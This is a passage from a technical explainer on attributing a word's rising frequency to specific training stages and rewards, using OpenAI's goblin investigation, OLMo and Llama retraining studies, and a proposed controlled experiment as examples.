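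A word can become much more frequent at a stage whose training data seldom contain it. Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the published post-training data for Olmo 3, and found that DPO made the model write more fan fiction with questionable content. They used a pattern search to remove such examples from the preference pairs and trained again. The model still wrote more of it after DPO than before, and the reduction from filtering was too small to rule out chance. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. They attribute the increase to other preference pairs, perhaps ordinary fan fiction, amplifying a habit from SFT. The search may also have missed some examples.

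Related text can have a large effect too. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B with 0.135% of the tokens replaced, mostly by scientific papers. Similar papers were paired, and a coin flip decided which of the two to insert. The new model gave the tokens of the held-out papers probabilities about 4.3% higher, on average, than the original model did, although neither model had trained on them. Inserting a paper raised its token probabilities by only about another 2.3%. The test measured the likelihood of whole documents, but it suggests that a word could become more common because the model trained on more related text, even if that text rarely included the word.

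A rise during RL doesn't mean that the reward targets the word, either. In the KL formula for the optimum, let $t = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $t$ means a stronger influence of the reward. If a share $s$ of the responses contains the word, differentiating the formula gives

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = s(1-s)\,\big(\bar R_{\text{with}} - \bar R_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the two averages are the mean rewards of responses with and without the word. The word becomes more common whenever responses that contain it score higher on average, for whatever reason.

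Suppose half of a model's answers are playful, and "goblin" appears in 10% of the playful answers and 1% of the plain ones. The reward is 1 for a playful answer and 0 for a plain one. Answers with "goblin" then have an average reward of 0.91, and the others 0.48. As the model learns to be playful all the time, the share of answers with the word rises from 5.5% to 10%, even though the reward does not depend on the word.

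The example also suggests a way to test whether the reward favors only playfulness. At the optimum, such a reward would leave the word in 10% of playful answers. If the share rises to 30%, the reward probably responds to the word itself or to something more closely tied to it than playfulness is. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, so a share slightly above 10% would be weak evidence of this.

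The stage with the largest jump may also be amplifying something from an earlier stage. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the researchers put the original and altered models through the same SFT, DPO and RL, with identical data and seeds. They measured how much more likely an inserted document was than its held-out partner. This effect was 70% of its mid-training size after SFT, 90% after DPO and 89% after RL. DPO therefore enlarged the effect by more than a quarter, although both models trained on the same preference pairs and the difference between them came from mid-training, two stages earlier.

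### OpenAI's goblin investigation

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward. The company's staff had access to the training runs and rewards, so they could do much more than compare finished models.

OpenAI first counted "goblin" and "gremlin" when it checked GPT-5.1 for verbal tics, after users had complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher had happened to see the two words a few times and asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Like any comparison between releases, this one didn't show which part of training was responsible. OpenAI adds that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

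After GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one of the options, "Nerdy", came with a system prompt that asked for enthusiasm and playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore higher than in the rest of ChatGPT by a factor of

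$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

This gave OpenAI good reason to examine that personality's training, but it doesn't show that the training was at fault. The prompt itself encourages whimsical metaphors, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more often than other users.

The most direct evidence comes from the next step, in which OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare RL outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 favoring those outputs. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more out of 21 would favor them only about 1.3% of the time.

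Under the formula above, a higher average score is enough to make a word more common. The audit therefore supports the claim that the Nerdy reward favoured goblins during training. It doesn't show how strongly, because OpenAI gives no average score difference. It also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or the playful answers they tended to appear in.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without the prompt. The company therefore tracked mentions during training with and without it, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour. This is plausible because the model uses the same weights with and without the prompt, so training could raise the word's probability by a similar factor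 in both cases.

However, another reward or dataset that favoured creatures under both conditions could produce the same parallel rise. The change in ordinary use also varied more by personality than the training result might suggest. According to PC Gamer, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with the Nerdy personality and by 265% with the Friendly one, but fell with Efficient and Professional. These figures don't contradict the training measurements, because each personality has its own prompt and its own users.

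OpenAI also describes how the habit could pass from one training stage or model to another. RL makes a model mention creatures more often, developers reuse some of its outputs as SFT examples, and the model trained on them mentions creatures even more readily. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". From the same search, it classified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 could therefore have learned the habit from its SFT data, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of these examples there were or how many came from earlier models.

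GPT-5.5 used the creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. GPT-5.5 was never released with the Nerdy personality, so the Nerdy prompt can't explain why it mentioned goblins. Its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so both the reward and the SFT examples remain possible sources.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This confirms that many of the mentions had come from Nerdy conversations. It doesn't test the training explanation, because retiring a personality changes the model's prompts but not its weights. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. If goblin mentions become rare in a model trained this way, the drop alone won't show which change was responsible.

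For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI relied on an instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that it begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and allows exceptions only where a creature is clearly relevant. Anyone counting how often the model mentions goblins in Codex would first have to remove this instruction, which can be done with a command OpenAI published.

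OpenAI's own investigation gives good evidence that the Nerdy reward made the model mention goblins more often, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote about them in the first place. Outsiders also can't check the underlying data. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of two training runs that differ only in whether they include the Nerdy reward, which would show how much of the rise the reward caused.

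### Searching the data and scoring matched texts

The table ranks four kinds of follow-up evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A search of the stage's data | Where the model could have learned the word | Whether it learned the word there |
| Scores for matched texts with and without the word | Whether the reward favours the word itself | How much this changed the model |
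| Retraining without the suspected data or reward | Whether its removal changed the result in this run | Whether other runs would agree |
| The same retraining with several seeds | The average effect and how much it varies | Whether it holds for other models and recipes |

Searching the data takes little effort and often turns up a likely source, such as the software-tool examples that contained "serendipity". But the number of matches is hard to interpret by itself. For SFT, it helps to compare the word's rate in the examples with its rate in the parent checkpoint's own answers to the same prompts. If the word appears 0.3 times per 1,000 tokens in the examples and 0.5 times in the parent's answers, imitating the examples should make it rarer, so a rise would need another explanation.

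For preference tuning, the useful comparison is between preferred and rejected answers, adjusted for length as Peng and colleagues did for "not X, but Y". Bhalla and colleagues tested how well such differences predict the outcome of training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. They calculated how much more active each group of related features was on Dolci's preferred answers than on the rejected ones, then measured how much the same groups had changed in the model's responses after DPO.

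The predictions matched the changes closely across the whole dataset ($R^2 = 0.9$, where 1 is a perfect fit). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$), perhaps because each kind often made up only about 0.1% of the data. Searching preference data can therefore be a good guide to broad changes in style. It is probably less reliable for a rare word, or for prompts unlike those in Dolci, which also supplied the test prompts.

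Matched scoring tests the reward itself. The researcher takes an answer with the word, replaces the word with an ordinary alternative, and scores both versions. For example, "there is a little goblin in your code" could become "there is a little bug in your code". Peng and colleagues express the difference as

$$d = \frac{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{edited}}}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the original answers. Dividing by it makes reward models with different scales comparable.

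The edit should change the wording but keep the content. For instance, cutting "not X, but Y" down to Y also removes the claim that X is wrong, so a lower score could reflect the missing content.

If OpenAI had also scored matched edits, it would have known whether the Nerdy reward favoured goblins or just playfulness. The remedy depends on which it was. If the reward responds to the word, replacing "goblin" with "bug" before scoring would remove the incentive. If it responds to playfulness, playful answers would still score higher after the replacement, and goblins would still become more common along with them.

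Even if the reward model was used in the training being studied, a small preference for the word may have had little effect compared with the other rewards, so the next step is to train again without it.

### Rerunning an open pipeline

The OLMo 2 experiment shows how closely two runs can match. The researchers reconstructed the order in which the original model had read its mid-training data and changed only the selected passages, so the original run could serve as the comparison. A coin flip decided which document in each pair was inserted, so a consistent difference within pairs could be attributed to inclusion in the training data. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

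This design also provides information that a data search can't. Documents inserted early had a larger immediate effect because the learning rate was still high, but most of that effect faded. By the end of mid-training, the remaining effects of early and late documents were almost the same size. A researcher looking for the source of a word therefore couldn't assume that the most recent examples mattered most. Repetition was a better guide because the effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32 tested.

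Bhalla and colleagues came closer to a retraining test for a word. They planted several habits in a model, including one they called "Goblin Weave". For this habit, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in Dolci's SFT data to bring in goblins. They did the same to the preferred answers in 5% of the DPO pairs and kept the rejected answers neutral. After training on this data, Llama 3.1 8B discussed goblins in about half of its responses to benchmark questions.

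They then repeated the DPO stage with measures to stop the model from learning the habit. One was to leave goblin-related tokens out of training. Another subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s(x,y)$ measures how strongly the answer shows the unwanted trait, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. During training, they also tried adding a prompt that explained the goblins, and shifting the model's internal activity toward the trait so that training would instill less of the habit in the model itself. All four measures substantially reduced the goblins.

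The experiment shows that a realistic post-training recipe can teach a model to write about goblins, and that a developer can counteract the habit during DPO. It does not test OpenAI's explanation, because the goblins came directly from example answers and there was no RL with a reward limited to one personality. The planted share of 5% is also very high, nearly 300 times the share of OLMo's SFT examples that contain "serendipity".

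In another set of runs, Bhalla and colleagues studied habits that the model already learned from Dolci during DPO, such as bold type, em dashes and emoji, instead of planting new ones. They targeted one habit at a time and retrained the model. In many cases, the other habits became rarer too. For instance, some of the filters used to find bold type seem to have detected decorative formatting in general, so they also removed part of the training signal for em dashes and emoji.

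If a word becomes rarer after such filtering, the model's use of it therefore depended on something the filter removed, but perhaps not on the examples the filter was meant to remove. Editing the word in place is more precise. Kou and colleagues did this with "wait", training a model on the same solutions with and without the word.

### How much one run can mislead

Two runs with the same recipe and data will still differ somewhat. OLMo 2's developers had also repeated the mid-training stage with another seed. On documents that neither run had seen, the average token probability differed by about 0.01%. For a single document the difference was typically around 0.75%, well below the average effect of 2.2% from inserting a previously unseen document once. At this stage, one pair of runs is therefore quite informative about an average over thousands of documents.

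RL can be much less predictable. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the small chat model Qwen3.5-2B 60 times with GRPO. Every run used the same prompts in the same order, and the model set its own reward by rating each answer from 0 to 9. Half the runs used one way of asking for the rating, and half used another. The models ended up writing in very different styles. Some professed love for the universe, while others produced strings of hyphenated words or praised their own answers as "a full Band 10/10".

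Zhong calls this a toy project, and letting a model set its own reward probably produces more drift than rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems. But the project shows that RL runs starting from the same checkpoint can end up far apart. If a researcher removes a reward, trains once and finds fewer mentions of goblins, the change may come from the random seed rather than the missing reward.

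### A decisive experiment for one word

Peng and colleagues outline a controlled test for "not X, but Y" that would work just as well for a single word. Suppose "underscore" rises from 0.5 to 2.0 uses per 1,000 tokens during DPO, and the researcher suspects the preference pairs that contain it.

1. Start every run from the same SFT checkpoint, with the same prompts, number of updates and settings.
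2. Prepare three versions of the preference data. Leave the first unchanged. In the second, replace "underscore" with a synonym wherever it occurs, in both preferred and rejected answers. In the third, make the same number of replacements to an unrelated word, to check whether editing the data has an effect of its own.
3. Train on each version with several seeds.
4. Have every resulting model answer the same new prompts. Count "underscore", a few related words such as "highlight", and the length of the answers.
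5. Decide before training how large a difference would count as support for the suspicion.

The share of the rise that depends on the word's presence in the pairs is then

$$\frac{R_{\text{unchanged}} - R_{\text{replaced}}}{R_{\text{unchanged}} - R_{\text{parent}}}$$

If the rate is 2.0 with the unchanged data and 0.8 with the word replaced, the share is 1.2 out of 1.5, or 80%. If the rate still reaches 2.0, the increase doesn't depend on the word appearing in the pairs, and the researcher should look at other features of the preferred answers, such as their length or formality. The replacements should use several synonyms. If they all used "highlight", training might make that word more common at the expense of "underscore" and so exaggerate the effect.

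The number of seeds needed depends on how much the rate varies between them. If the standard deviation is 0.4, about six runs per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.75, half of the original rise. If it is 0.2, three runs would be enough.

To test both causes that OpenAI proposes for the goblins, a researcher would do four kinds of training run, combining SFT examples with or without creature words and RL with or without the Nerdy reward. The researcher would then count mentions of goblins before and after RL, both with and without the Nerdy prompt.

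If the model learned the habit from the SFT examples, removing the creature words from them should lower the rate before RL begins. If the Nerdy reward caused the later spread, switching it off should stop the rise both with and without the Nerdy prompt. If mentions of goblins still became more common without the prompt, something else in training must have contributed. Only OpenAI can run this test on its own models, but outsiders could try a similar one on Olmo 3 by rewarding playful answers under a single system prompt and checking whether creature words also become more common under others.
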